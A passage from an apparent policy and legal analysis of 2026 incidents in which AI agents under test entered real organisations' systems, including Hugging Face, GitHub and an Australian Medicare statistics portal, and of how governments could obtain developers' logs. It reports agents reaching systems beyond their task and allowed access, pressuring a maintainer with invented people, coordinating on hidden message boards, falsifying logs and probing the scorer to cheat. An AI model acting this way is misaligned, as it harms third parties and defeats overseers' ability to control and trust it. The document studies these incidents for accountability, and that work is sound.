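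Irregular has not said how many organisations were affected, as The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* mentions only "a few interactions". The Israeli news site CTech reports that Irregular traced the incidents to a single test scenario, in which engineers had picked a company name that turned out to match a real domain. If so, models from several developers may have entered the same company's systems. But Anthropic describes its three July incidents as three different scenarios with three different victims, and only one of them involved a matching name. Irregular's explanation can therefore cover at most part of what its customers have disclosed. Those disclosures add up to eight organisations, not including the ones in the January case, though some of the eight may be counted more than once.

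### The British institute's own agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which led the cybersecurity part of the 2025 joint tests, ran a simulated hacking exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

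In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project on GitHub, an American platform for sharing code. It then invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, who refused the change. Agents also sent strangers files and messages, some of them harmful. AISI found no damage, so under the OECD's definitions these cases were probably hazards rather than incidents, though AISI admits that several came close to causing damage.

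AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them what else they could or could not do with it. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. They reported the activity to GitHub before publishing. OpenAI learned of its model's part on 3 August, six days after the discovery, and published its own post the next day.

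In this case the activity came from a government body using models from two companies in another country, and the recipients could have been anywhere. Britain coordinates the network of AI safety institutes, so the obvious office for a foreign government to contact about the messages would also have been the one under investigation.

### Whose country was affected

The table sets out who was where. The home country of every model was the United States.

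| Developer | Tester | Date of the entry | Affected party | Affected country | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | United States, by the company's base | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment (Israel) | From April | Three organisations | Not published | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment (Israel) | January | Unnamed third parties | Not published | Anthropic |
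| OpenAI | Irregular (Israel) | Not published | One website | Not published | Irregular |
| Meta | Irregular (Israel) | Not published | One company | Not published | Not published |
| Google | Irregular (Israel) | May | Three companies | Not published | Not published |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI (United Kingdom) | 25–28 July | GitHub and some of its users | United States for GitHub; not published for the users | AISI |

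When the tester is in Israel or Britain, some of the evidence may be in a second country. The developer has the model and usually the agent log. The tester may have the test environment's settings, its network records and the messages in which the two companies agreed who would cut off internet access. Those messages matter a good deal when each company could blame the other. An affected third country would need help from both governments or voluntary cooperation from both companies.

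The disclosures don't show that any agent crossed a border, since almost none of them identifies the affected country. The unnamed companies may all be American. In July Anthropic withheld most of its logs to protect the organisations concerned, which is fair because publishing a victim's weaknesses invites further attacks. But a government reading Anthropic's post cannot tell whether any of those organisations is on its territory. The 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package are even harder to locate, since anybody in the world could have installed it in that hour.

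In the one case where the affected organisation noticed first, OpenAI notified it nine days after the agents first ran commands on the organisation's servers. Anthropic had to find its incidents in old records, which took about three months for the April incident and longer for the January one. It notified the organisations within three days of finding the three July cases. Most of the delay came before anyone looked, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten that part.

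### What OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research

The most detailed outside account of any of these incidents came from two American non-profits, METR, which measures what AI models can do by themselves, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. On 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to Hugging Face, the two groups agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These were which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, what their reasoning text shows, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

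*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. The three investigators planned to work at OpenAI's premises for two days but stayed for six, because OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They were free to describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and they made some changes in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report marks it. One marked removal concerns how OpenAI trained the main model.

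OpenAI supplied about 1,300 agent logs with the full reasoning text, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised inside its network. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, including, it said, for its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the kind of rerun that later changed Anthropic's account.

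The investigators could still check whether the data was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the log of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the logs captured a little over 90% of it. The check works well for careless omissions but less well for deliberate ones, because OpenAI supplied both datasets. If a message was missing from the board data, the check could not reveal that its log was missing too. The investigators saw no sign of removals.

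The agents had tampered with at least 96 of the logs, about 7%, by falsifying records of their actions. The investigators believe the agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test, not people. Every falsified entry they found was a small, obvious trial, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A court or foreign investigator would therefore need to check an agent's log against records the agent could not reach, such as the victim's server logs.

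The logs often ran to millions of words, too many for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and checked samples by hand. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading. They say they might not have noticed if it had misled them on purpose.

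With those reservations, they concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model. Agents recognised in their reasoning text that the attack was outside their task and wrong, but joined anyway. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat.

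OpenAI's first disclosure said the agents were trying to obtain the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues found instead that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and that many had already worked out the required answers.

### Investigation by invitation

The report came out on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. It is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own (Fortune, 2026). Few government agencies could have done as much in that time, and probably none could have done it without the company's help in understanding its data. The investigators describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

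But OpenAI set the investigation's scope. It limited the period to 26 June–13 July, which left out the agents' earlier message boards in May and their attack on OpenAI's own network up to 19 July. The agreement also excluded the extent of the damage, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The June decision to let the evaluation continue is therefore known only from the company's report, which Wijk and colleagues did not see before publication and did not check. The invited investigators had agreed not to ask which systems the agents had touched or what OpenAI's staff knew at the time, the first things an affected country would want to know.

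OpenAI brought in a security company, CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The technical report describes it as among the experts "retained to assist counsel", meaning OpenAI's lawyers. Companies in the United States often hire forensic experts this way to try to keep the experts' work confidential if somebody sues, and OpenAI might object on those grounds if a foreign authority asked for CrowdStrike's findings.

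METR had argued for a broader investigation. According to The Decoder, METR's position is that a full investigation would also trace the behaviour back to the training that produced it and test whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic is closer to this. It runs for eight weeks, covers logs from outside the dates of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it needs. The January incident came to light during the preparations, so inviting an outside investigator can reveal facts that the company didn't know.

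AISI also intends to have METR review its July runs, but was still settling the scope when it published. METR, a non-profit, would then be the outside investigator for two rival developers and a government institute. It cannot require any of them to hand over documents. It refuses payment, which removes one pressure, but it still depends on companies agreeing to be reviewed, and one that disliked its findings could choose not to ask it again.

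### Police, regulators and foreign governments

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies by 16 July, when it did not yet know who the attacker was. It did not name the agencies or their country. OpenAI's account of its response mentions lawyers, CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research and the affected companies, but no police force or regulator. Neither company's account gives the outcome of the police report or makes clear whether a criminal investigation followed. If one did, the investigators would have had to adjust to an unusual suspect, an American company that had come forward within days and was helping the victim.

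Less is public about the organisations entered in the Irregular tests. Anthropic's July post and OpenAI's August post mention notifying the affected organisations but do not mention notifying any government. A victim may have gone to its own police without saying so. To act on its own initiative, a foreign government would have needed to know that an organisation in its country was affected, and a developer could have told it in confidence without publishing any names. Australia's parliament questioned OpenAI in public about the Medicare portal, which it could do because OpenAI had written to the agency that ran the portal.

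## The Medicare portal incident, June to October 2026

In the early morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) and failed. At around 4 or 5 a.m., it then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers and academics look up aggregated figures. These times come from Information Age's timeline, which draws on correspondence that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November.

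The entry occurred at 4 a.m. on Friday 19 June in Canberra, which was 11 a.m. on Thursday 18 June at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and most press reports use the 18 June date. Reports that OpenAI gave notice 84 days later count from the Californian date of the entry to the Australian date of the notice. Using Australian dates for both, the gap was 83 days.

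The agent first used the portal as any visitor would. Defence Minister Richard Marles said that when the portal refused some of the agent's requests, it chose to "scale the fence", Information Age reported in September. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed at the time.

### From the entry to OpenAI's email

The attack on Hugging Face in July led OpenAI to search its older runs, where it found the entry into the Medicare portal. Its security team had recorded the entry by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) says OpenAI learned of it on 11 August, which may be the same day in Californian time.

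Australia bears some of the responsibility for those 54 days. OpenAI had the agent log and had not searched it, but Services Australia ran the server and noticed nothing wrong either. In September, the government set up a taskforce to look into why nobody in Australia had detected the intrusion.

OpenAI alone was responsible for the next 29 days of delay. On 1 September, almost three weeks after the security team recorded the breach, OpenAI's Sam Altman met Marles and did not mention it. It is not publicly known whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

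On 5 September OpenAI admitted to a different incident, in which its agents had taken over wiki sites and used them as message boards. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that the company said such incidents called for more openness. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the episode, which involved a German site, only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Fortune that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had put pressure on anyone. By 5 September the company had known about the Medicare portal incident for 24 days, and it waited about four more days before writing to Services Australia.

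OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. But the notice it eventually sent was only five paragraphs long, and one of its assurances, about credentials, held for less than three weeks.

### The email and the mailbox

An email from OpenAI's security team arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September in a public mailbox that Services Australia keeps for reports of weaknesses in its systems. The company wrote that it was reporting "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. It named the statistics page concerned and said the model had not needed a private account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and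 settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

OpenAI recommended that the responsible team investigate the vulnerability. It also offered a briefing and "supporting evidence as available", and signed off with "Best".

OpenAI's email contained the essential facts but presented them as a tip about a weakness. Someone going through a mailbox full of such tips had to read on to learn that an intruder had already used the weakness, and that the intruder belonged to OpenAI. This probably affected how the agency handled the email. Staff first checked whether the weakness was real, as they would with any tip, and alerted other agencies only after confirming it.

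Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report had not met those requirements.

### Fourteen days inside the government

Services Australia checked the mailbox once a day, according to Guardian reporting summarised in *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a compilation by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks incidents involving AI agents. The email arrived before dawn on Thursday, so on that schedule somebody should have seen it that day. The cybersecurity team came across it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, 35 and a half hours after it arrived.

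The timeline shows no further step until Monday 14 September, when the team began testing whether the weakness was real. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. Work to repair and strengthen the system had also begun by then. Analysts in the agency's round-the-clock cybersecurity operations centre kept working overnight. On Tuesday 15 September the agency confirmed the weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

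The news took another four days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. The ninth day after the email was Saturday 19 September, which fits Information Age's earlier report that the notice reached Albanese "on the weekend". He then spoke to Altman and complained about the delay and the way OpenAI had made contact.

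Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, the Guardian reported. OpenAI had offered a briefing and evidence 12 days earlier. An offer of evidence from a foreign developer is worth taking up quickly, even if the agency still has to confirm the weakness on its own system. Services Australia may have had good reasons for working alone at first, but none are public.

Albanese announced the breach from New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) appeared at 7.14 a.m. AEST on Thursday 24 September (the afternoon of the 23rd in New York). In the days before, according to the tabled messages, government staff had worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready.

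| From | To | Interval | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry, 19 June | OpenAI's internal record, 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI's, which had the log; Services Australia also missed the entry |
| Internal record | Email, 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI's |
| Email | First reading, 11 September | 35.5 hours | Services Australia's, at a mailbox OpenAI chose |
| First reading | Report to ASD, 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia's |
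| Report to ASD | Prime Minister's office, 19 September | 4 days | The federal government's |
| Prime Minister's office | Public announcement, 24 September | 5 days | The federal government's |

The public learned of the entry 97 days after it happened. OpenAI first told the Australian government by email on day 83, about 86% of the way through that period. Albanese blamed the company, and the dates largely support his account. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the government had taken the same 14 days, Australians would have known by 26 August.

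The government's share is smaller but harder to excuse as a new kind of problem, because an unread mailbox and a quiet weekend are ordinary. A phone call from OpenAI to ASD on 10 September could have saved five days. Some of the remaining time was probably useful, since ministers had to find out which other systems were affected before answering questions in public.

### What the agent took

OpenAI published its own account on 28 September in California (29 September in Australia). The company said the model ran commands on the portal's server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. The model also looked at source code. According to Playtech's *OpenAI explică oficial cum agentul său a spart un portal*, a Romanian article that draws on Ars Technica, OpenAI maintains that the model was still looking for the medicine figures when it did so.

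Like OpenAI, Albanese said on 24 September that patients' details did not appear to be affected. Marles added that the Medicare system had "not been in any way compromised", because the portal is separate from it. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information, which goes further than the company's or the government's statements. The credentials and source code were not meant for the public, but they are not patient data.

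OpenAI's email had reported no evidence that credentials were accessed, but its statement 18 days later listed them among what was accessed. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* suggested that this might explain the government's alarm. Press reports of the credential access rely on OpenAI's admission, so they are not independent evidence from an Australian investigation. As Playtech notes, OpenAI has not said publicly whose credentials they were, what they gave access to, or whether they would have worked on other systems. There is also no public evidence that anyone used them afterwards.

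Even so, the mistake could have mattered in practice, because an agency told that an intruder took no passwords has less reason to replace them at once. But Services Australia was strengthening the system from 14 September and may have replaced them anyway, and OpenAI may have corrected itself privately before the 28th.

The change is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's assurance on patient records. Like the earlier claim about credentials, it says that the company's review has found no evidence, and nobody outside the company has checked it against the agent log. It is better supported than the credentials claim was, because the government says the portal was a standalone system for aggregate statistics.

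It is also unclear what the agent wrote to the server. OpenAI mentioned one small test file in September and "files" in its later statement, while Albanese said the agent had written data to a government database.

### Whether the portal was already open

Some security researchers doubted that the agent had broken in at all. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that Recorded Future News, the publisher of The Record, had reviewed archived copies of the website. The portal's own code sent statistics queries to an address that required no login, so the agent may simply have gone where the site directed it. Bot Mutiny adds, from the same review, that an upgrade in March 2025 had allowed guest access, that the internal file names Albanese mentioned may have been visible in the site's published code, and that the files the agent wrote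 may have been chart images, which the portal had produced for every chart request since at least 2018.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was "still unclear" whether the case was a hack in the normal sense.

The article appeared on 25 September, three days before OpenAI's statement, which considerably weakens the article's argument. Guest access could explain how an agent got statistics without logging in, but it does not easily explain the commands or the credentials. OpenAI also had good reason to describe the entry as ordinary use of a badly configured site, if it could. Yet it wrote that the model had discovered a way to gain non-public access and that this "should not have happened".

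The review shows that the portal was poorly protected, which fits Kwon's later description of the breach as "not super-sophisticated". Gallagher, whose department oversees the portal, asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer open-data site. When Martin wrote, neither side had released the agent log, so outsiders could not see which requests the portal had refused before the agent got in. They therefore could not check Albanese's remark that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The taskforce was also to examine whether the agent or OpenAI had broken any Australian law.

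### The other Australian bodies

When he announced the breach, Albanese named three other bodies whose websites OpenAI's agents might have used: AIHW, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales (NSW). Marles called those contacts "entirely normal" and said the agents had accessed only public information. OpenAI's statement four days later was less reassuring, and a fifth Australian body came to light within the week.

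| Body | What the models obtained | What they did not obtain, according to OpenAI | Date OpenAI told it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victorian Department of Health | Settings and aggregate survey results from a reporting system, using an exposed access key | Individual medical records or identifiable survey answers | 10 September |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Configuration, records of operational jobs and website metadata, through a public crime map | Crime records of individuals | 18 September |
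| AIHW | Statistics that appear to have been public | Anything behind its access controls | 24 September |
| NSW National Parks and Wildlife Service | Summary fire statistics that the service did not offer publicly | Personal information | 1 October |

Marles's description fits the AIHW downloads, though agents had also made separate, unsuccessful attempts to get past the access controls there. It doesn't fit the crime bureau case, in which the system returned material about its own workings. The Victorian case is ambiguous. OpenAI considers it unclear whether the information should have been accessible, since that depends on the policies of the agency that runs the system. Marles may have been relying on what ministers knew that morning, but OpenAI had written to the Victorian department two weeks earlier and to the crime bureau six days earlier.

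AIHW was the last of the three to receive notice. OpenAI said the activity there had not met its disclosure thresholds because the access seemed consistent with public use. It has not published those thresholds. The failed attempts were evidently not enough to trigger a notice, but a government would want to hear about them because the same agent may succeed at the next address it tries, as it did in the early hours of 19 June.

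The parks case became public on 2 October. *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH, describes a model that queried the parks service's fire-history system in ways that went beyond the system's intended use. TechRadar adds that the model had been researching wildfire statistics and worked out details of the underlying database that the service did not mean to expose. The NSW Premier's Department believes that this also happened in June. OpenAI told state officials on 1 October, one day before the news became public, compared with 14 days in the Medicare case.

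### The hearing on 6 October

Jason Kwon began his evidence to parliament's joint select committee on AI with an apology. The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". Asked about the delay, Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the people affected, Information Age reported. He said the company had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

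He also said that OpenAI should use the right channels so that several parts of a government hear about an incident. In September the company had sent separate notices to federal and state bodies over two weeks. The Straits Times reports that he promised OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, give them regular updates and monitor its models more closely during training.

OpenAI was still searching for older incidents, using about 7,000 specialised processors to read the 50 petabytes of data under review. The review covers agent testing only as far back as November 2025. Kwon said the company had found no further incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public, and that it would adjust its approach if it found more. The parks service had learned of its own case only five days before he spoke, so the count could still grow.

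Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites, because other people might deliberately send agents against them. The advice is sensible, though somewhat awkward coming from OpenAI, since the incident with its own agent had just shown the need for it. OpenAI has also offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from its $1 billion Daybreak fund.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified by video link that the company had looked for unauthorised contact between its models and Australian government systems and found none. He said it would notify the Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected any. That is much shorter than OpenAI's 29-day wait, but the period would start only once Anthropic detected the activity, and the company had taken at least six months to find its January incident.

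Both companies told the committee that they would welcome a legal duty to report, acknowledging that they could currently decide for themselves whether to notify, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. By then, OpenAI had chosen when to write, which mailbox to use and which bodies had been affected seriously enough to be told. A country that receives no notice cannot tell whether there was no incident or the developer chose not to report one.

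### No visible role for agreements between governments

No public record shows that the Australia–Canada memorandum, the UK–Australia memorandum or any other agreement between governments played a part in the response. The notice went from a company to an agency in Canberra, then to other Australian agencies. The Prime Minister complained directly to Altman. ASD, which knew about the incident from 15 September, may have told its Five Eyes partners, but an intelligence agency would not normally announce this.

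Bot Mutiny reports that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that AI agents had made rudimentary hacking attempts against Library and Archives Canada. Canadian officials saw no sign that these had succeeded. Transluce also reported attempts in May and June on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites by agents it linked to OpenAI. OpenAI said much of that activity overlapped with cases in its own review. It is unsettled whether any of these attempts are connected to the Medicare entry.

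Australia and Canada each had a public body whose server logs might contain traces of such agents. Under their memorandum they could have compared those logs, with personal information removed, without asking OpenAI for anything.

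## How Australia could obtain the developer's records

OpenAI's log of the 19 June run would answer many of the questions left open after the Sydney hearing, such as whose credentials the agent took, which files it wrote and what the portal had blocked it from doing. Australia can ask OpenAI for the log or try to compel the company to produce it. Most ways of compelling it are criminal procedures that start with a police investigation.

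The Australian Federal Police (AFP) had not opened a criminal investigation. It told the parliamentary inquiry that nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the news aggregator HeadTopics' version of a November press report. In September, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the government had announced a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate. But a signals agency can't ask an American court for documents. Services Australia could have reported the entry to the police at any time after it confirmed the weakness. If it had, the AFP could have asked the American authorities to have the log preserved, even if no charges followed.

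### Asking OpenAI

Any Australian agency can ask OpenAI for the log without naming an offence, and the company decides whether to provide it. American law probably doesn't prevent disclosure, because the US Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose of its customers' communications, and the Medicare run had no customer.

This is also the quickest route. METR and Redwood Research finished their report within four weeks of agreeing terms with OpenAI. It is not publicly known whether Services Australia has accepted OpenAI's offer of evidence and received the log. OpenAI has published a summary for each affected body.

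The logs of the one or few runs that touched Australian addresses would be tiny compared with the 50 petabytes that OpenAI is searching. An Australian analyst could read them alongside the portal's server logs. Establishing whether those are all the relevant runs would be harder, and for that Australia depends on OpenAI's search.

In its September statement, OpenAI also promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments "identify, disclose, and respond to AI cyber behaviour". The government could turn that promise into written terms that cover the full log, the task instructions, the exact model version, and the staff messages from August and September, and that commit OpenAI to keeping all of them for a fixed period. A voluntary process is least likely to produce the staff messages, which OpenAI has the most reason to withhold because they would show why it waited 29 days.

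### Compulsory powers inside Australia

OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it would open an office in Sydney, so Australian authorities have somewhere to serve a document. Under the Crimes Act 1914, a magistrate can issue a warrant to search premises if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that evidence of an offence is there. Officers may also use computers at the premises to access data held elsewhere.

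Staff who sell products and talk to ministers are unlikely to have access to training logs. If one of them did, officers using that access would be copying records from an American server without the American government's consent, which raises the sovereignty problem from the *Lotus* case. A warrant in Sydney would be more useful for local emails, such as those about who in Australia knew of the breach before 10 September.

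The Cyber Security Act 2024 created a Cyber Incident Review Board, which examines serious incidents to draw lessons from them and does not assign blame. It can review an incident that involved novel methods or seriously concerns the public, and the Medicare case would arguably qualify on both grounds. If a company involved in the incident refuses a request for documents, the board's chair can require them, with a small civil penalty for refusal. The Act limits how anything the board collects can be used against the company that supplied it. That makes sense for a body that wants candour, but a prosecutor would have to get the log by another route. The government chose a taskforce and a rapid review for the Medicare case instead.

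The privacy commissioner can also demand documents, but only in connection with the handling of personal information. OpenAI and the government both say the agent did not access any.

### A parliamentary summons

Within days of Albanese's announcement, the joint select committee on AI called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). The committee could do this without suspecting an offence, as long as the request was connected with its inquiry. The hearing was on 6 October, less than two weeks after the announcement and much sooner than any court process would have allowed.

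Parliamentary committees can normally order witnesses to attend and produce papers, but in practice they cannot enforce the order against somebody who stays in California, as Sam Altman did without penalty. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, a house can fine a company up to $25,000 and a person up to $5,000, or imprison the person for up to six months. These penalties would do little to deter a company of OpenAI's size, though a refusal would have looked very bad in October 2026.

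Jason Kwon made useful admissions to the committee about the delay and the size of the review. If the committee had obtained the log, a prosecutor could not simply have used its copy in court. Section 16 of the Act stops courts from relying on evidence given to parliament as proof that it is true, or drawing inferences from it, which protects witnesses who speak freely. Police would have needed to obtain the original separately.

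### Help from the FBI

The AFP can contact the FBI without a treaty. The two forces post liaison officers to each other's countries, and each can share what it already holds or question a willing company. This might take only days. The FBI decides how much to do, and it cannot use American compulsory powers on an informal request alone.

It may have its own file if Hugging Face reported the July attack to it. If a federal grand jury has obtained OpenAI's records by subpoena, American rules keep the material secret, and a judge would have to approve its disclosure to an Australian prosecutor. Such contacts would probably be most useful for finding out what records exist, which the AFP needs to know before making a formal request.

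### Mutual legal assistance

Mutual legal assistance is the treaty process by which one government asks another to obtain evidence for a criminal case. Australia and the United States signed their treaty in 1997, and it took effect in 1999. For the Medicare log, the process would go like this:

1. The AFP opens an investigation and identifies the records it needs.
2. The Attorney-General's Department drafts the request, and the Attorney-General makes it.
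3. The US Department of Justice checks the request and may send it back for more detail.
4. A federal prosecutor applies to a judge, who can order OpenAI to produce the records.
5. OpenAI complies or contests the order, and the records travel back through both governments.

The request could cover the agent log, the task instructions and the staff messages, because the treaty isn't limited to communications companies or to customers' data. OpenAI's nationality doesn't matter, since the treaty is for getting evidence from people and companies in the other country.

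Under the American statute that governs foreign requests, a judge may issue a search warrant only if the same conduct in the United States would carry more than a year in prison. Simple unauthorised access to a computer to obtain information often carries a maximum sentence of one year under American federal law, rising to five if, for example, the information is worth more than $5,000. To meet that $5,000 condition, someone would have to put a value on the unpublished Medicare statistics. An order to produce documents has no such threshold and should be enough for a company that says it is cooperating.

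The main drawback is delay. The reporter Brandon How wrote in *Aust-US data access deal comes into effect* that Australian requests through the Justice Department could take up to 24 months. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. If Australia had sent a request on the day of Albanese's announcement, those figures suggest a reply would come between July 2027 and September 2028. Both figures are rough guides, because many such requests ask for the contents of private messages, for which American prosecutors need stronger evidence than for company records. A willing company could also shorten the last step considerably.

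Someone planning a civil claim can also seek the records through an American court. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, a federal judge may order a person or company in the district to produce documents for use in a foreign proceeding. An "interested person" can apply, so Services Australia could do so without going through the Justice Department. The US Supreme Court held in 2004 that the foreign case doesn't have to have started, provided that it is within reasonable contemplation. The judge may refuse the request, and may consider whether the applicant is trying to get around the limits of its own country's law.

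### Direct orders under the data-access agreement

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 partly because mutual legal assistance was slow. The Act allows the United States to make agreements under which foreign authorities send orders straight to American providers. Australia signed such an agreement in December 2021, and it took effect on 31 January 2024. The Australian Federal Police applies to an Australian judge or another authorised official for an *international production order*. A designated authority inside the Australian government checks the order and sends it to the company, which sends the data directly back without an American judge taking part.

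Three restrictions in the agreement's terms, published in the US Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement Between the Governments of the U.S. and Australia*, prevent Australia from using it to solve the Medicare problem.

Under Article 4, Australia may not intentionally target a "Receiving-Party Person", which for Australian orders means an American one. Article 1 defines the term to include corporations incorporated in the United States, such as OpenAI, a Delaware company, and anyone located there, such as the engineers who ran the test. Article 7 weakens any argument that the target is the agent, which is not a person. It requires the authorities to try to establish that someone other than an American uses or controls the account they are targeting, and OpenAI controlled whatever accounts its agent used. Australia could not target OpenAI's Australian staff instead, because Article 4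 also forbids targeting one person to get information about a Receiving-Party Person.

An order must concern an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Unauthorised access to restricted data under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code carries a maximum of two years. More serious computer offences carry up to ten years, but they generally involve a further crime or an impairment of data or communications. OpenAI said the agent deleted nothing, and nobody has reported that the portal stopped working.

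Covered data means communications, data that a company stores or processes "for a user", and the related traffic and subscriber information. The company must hold the data in its capacity as a provider of services to the public. OpenAI acts in that capacity when somebody in Melbourne uses ChatGPT. When it tests an unreleased model on its own tasks, there is no user, and the log is its own business record.

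If OpenAI ran the agent on rented machines, the log would count as covered data in an order to the cloud company, because that company was storing it for a user, OpenAI. But the order would again target an American company. Even if Parliament raised the penalty for unauthorised access to three years, an order to OpenAI itself would still fail on the other two grounds.

Requests to *preserve* data have looser conditions than orders to disclose it. Under Article 8 they need only relate to "crime", without the three-year minimum, and the ban on targeting Americans doesn't apply to them. They are still restricted to covered data, so they don't reach a developer's own test records, but they could reach traffic records that a cloud company holds for OpenAI.

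According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25*, judges and other authorised officials issued 105 orders under the agreement that year, and none the year before, when the system was not yet running. The designated authority sent 91 of them to providers. Most of the rest were not sent because of revocation, cancellation or timing, and the authority cancelled three because the judge who issued them had no power to do so. Only the AFP and the New South Wales police were certified to use the scheme. Victoria Police was not, although a Victorian department was among the bodies OpenAI's agents later reached.

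The orders mainly concerned terrorism (47), organised crime (46) and child abuse (35), and one order often covered several offences. Cybercrime and telecommunications offences appeared only seven times. Investigators said the material contributed to seven arrests and two convictions.

American companies objected to two orders because they thought the target was a US person. The AFP resolved both by showing that the target was not. The AFP could not have shown this for an order about the Medicare run.

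The total had reached 127 by 3 September 2025, according to Information Age's *Australia fast tracks access to US user data*. The article compares this with 12,827 Australian requests to Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple in 2023–24, which it says went through the slower channel between governments. That is doubtful, because the number comes from the companies' transparency reports, which mostly count requests that police send to them directly, often for basic subscriber details. It shows how much ordinary policing depends on American companies, but not how many mutual assistance requests Australia makes.

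The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security started a review of the order scheme on 2 July 2026 (PJCIS 2026). The agent had entered the Medicare portal 13 days earlier, but nobody in the Australian government knew. The committee could recommend changes to Australian law, but adding a category for developers' test records, or an exception to the rule on American targets, would need the US government's consent.

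The agreement leaves the other routes open. Article 10 preserves mutual legal assistance and any other lawful means of getting data.

### The Budapest Convention

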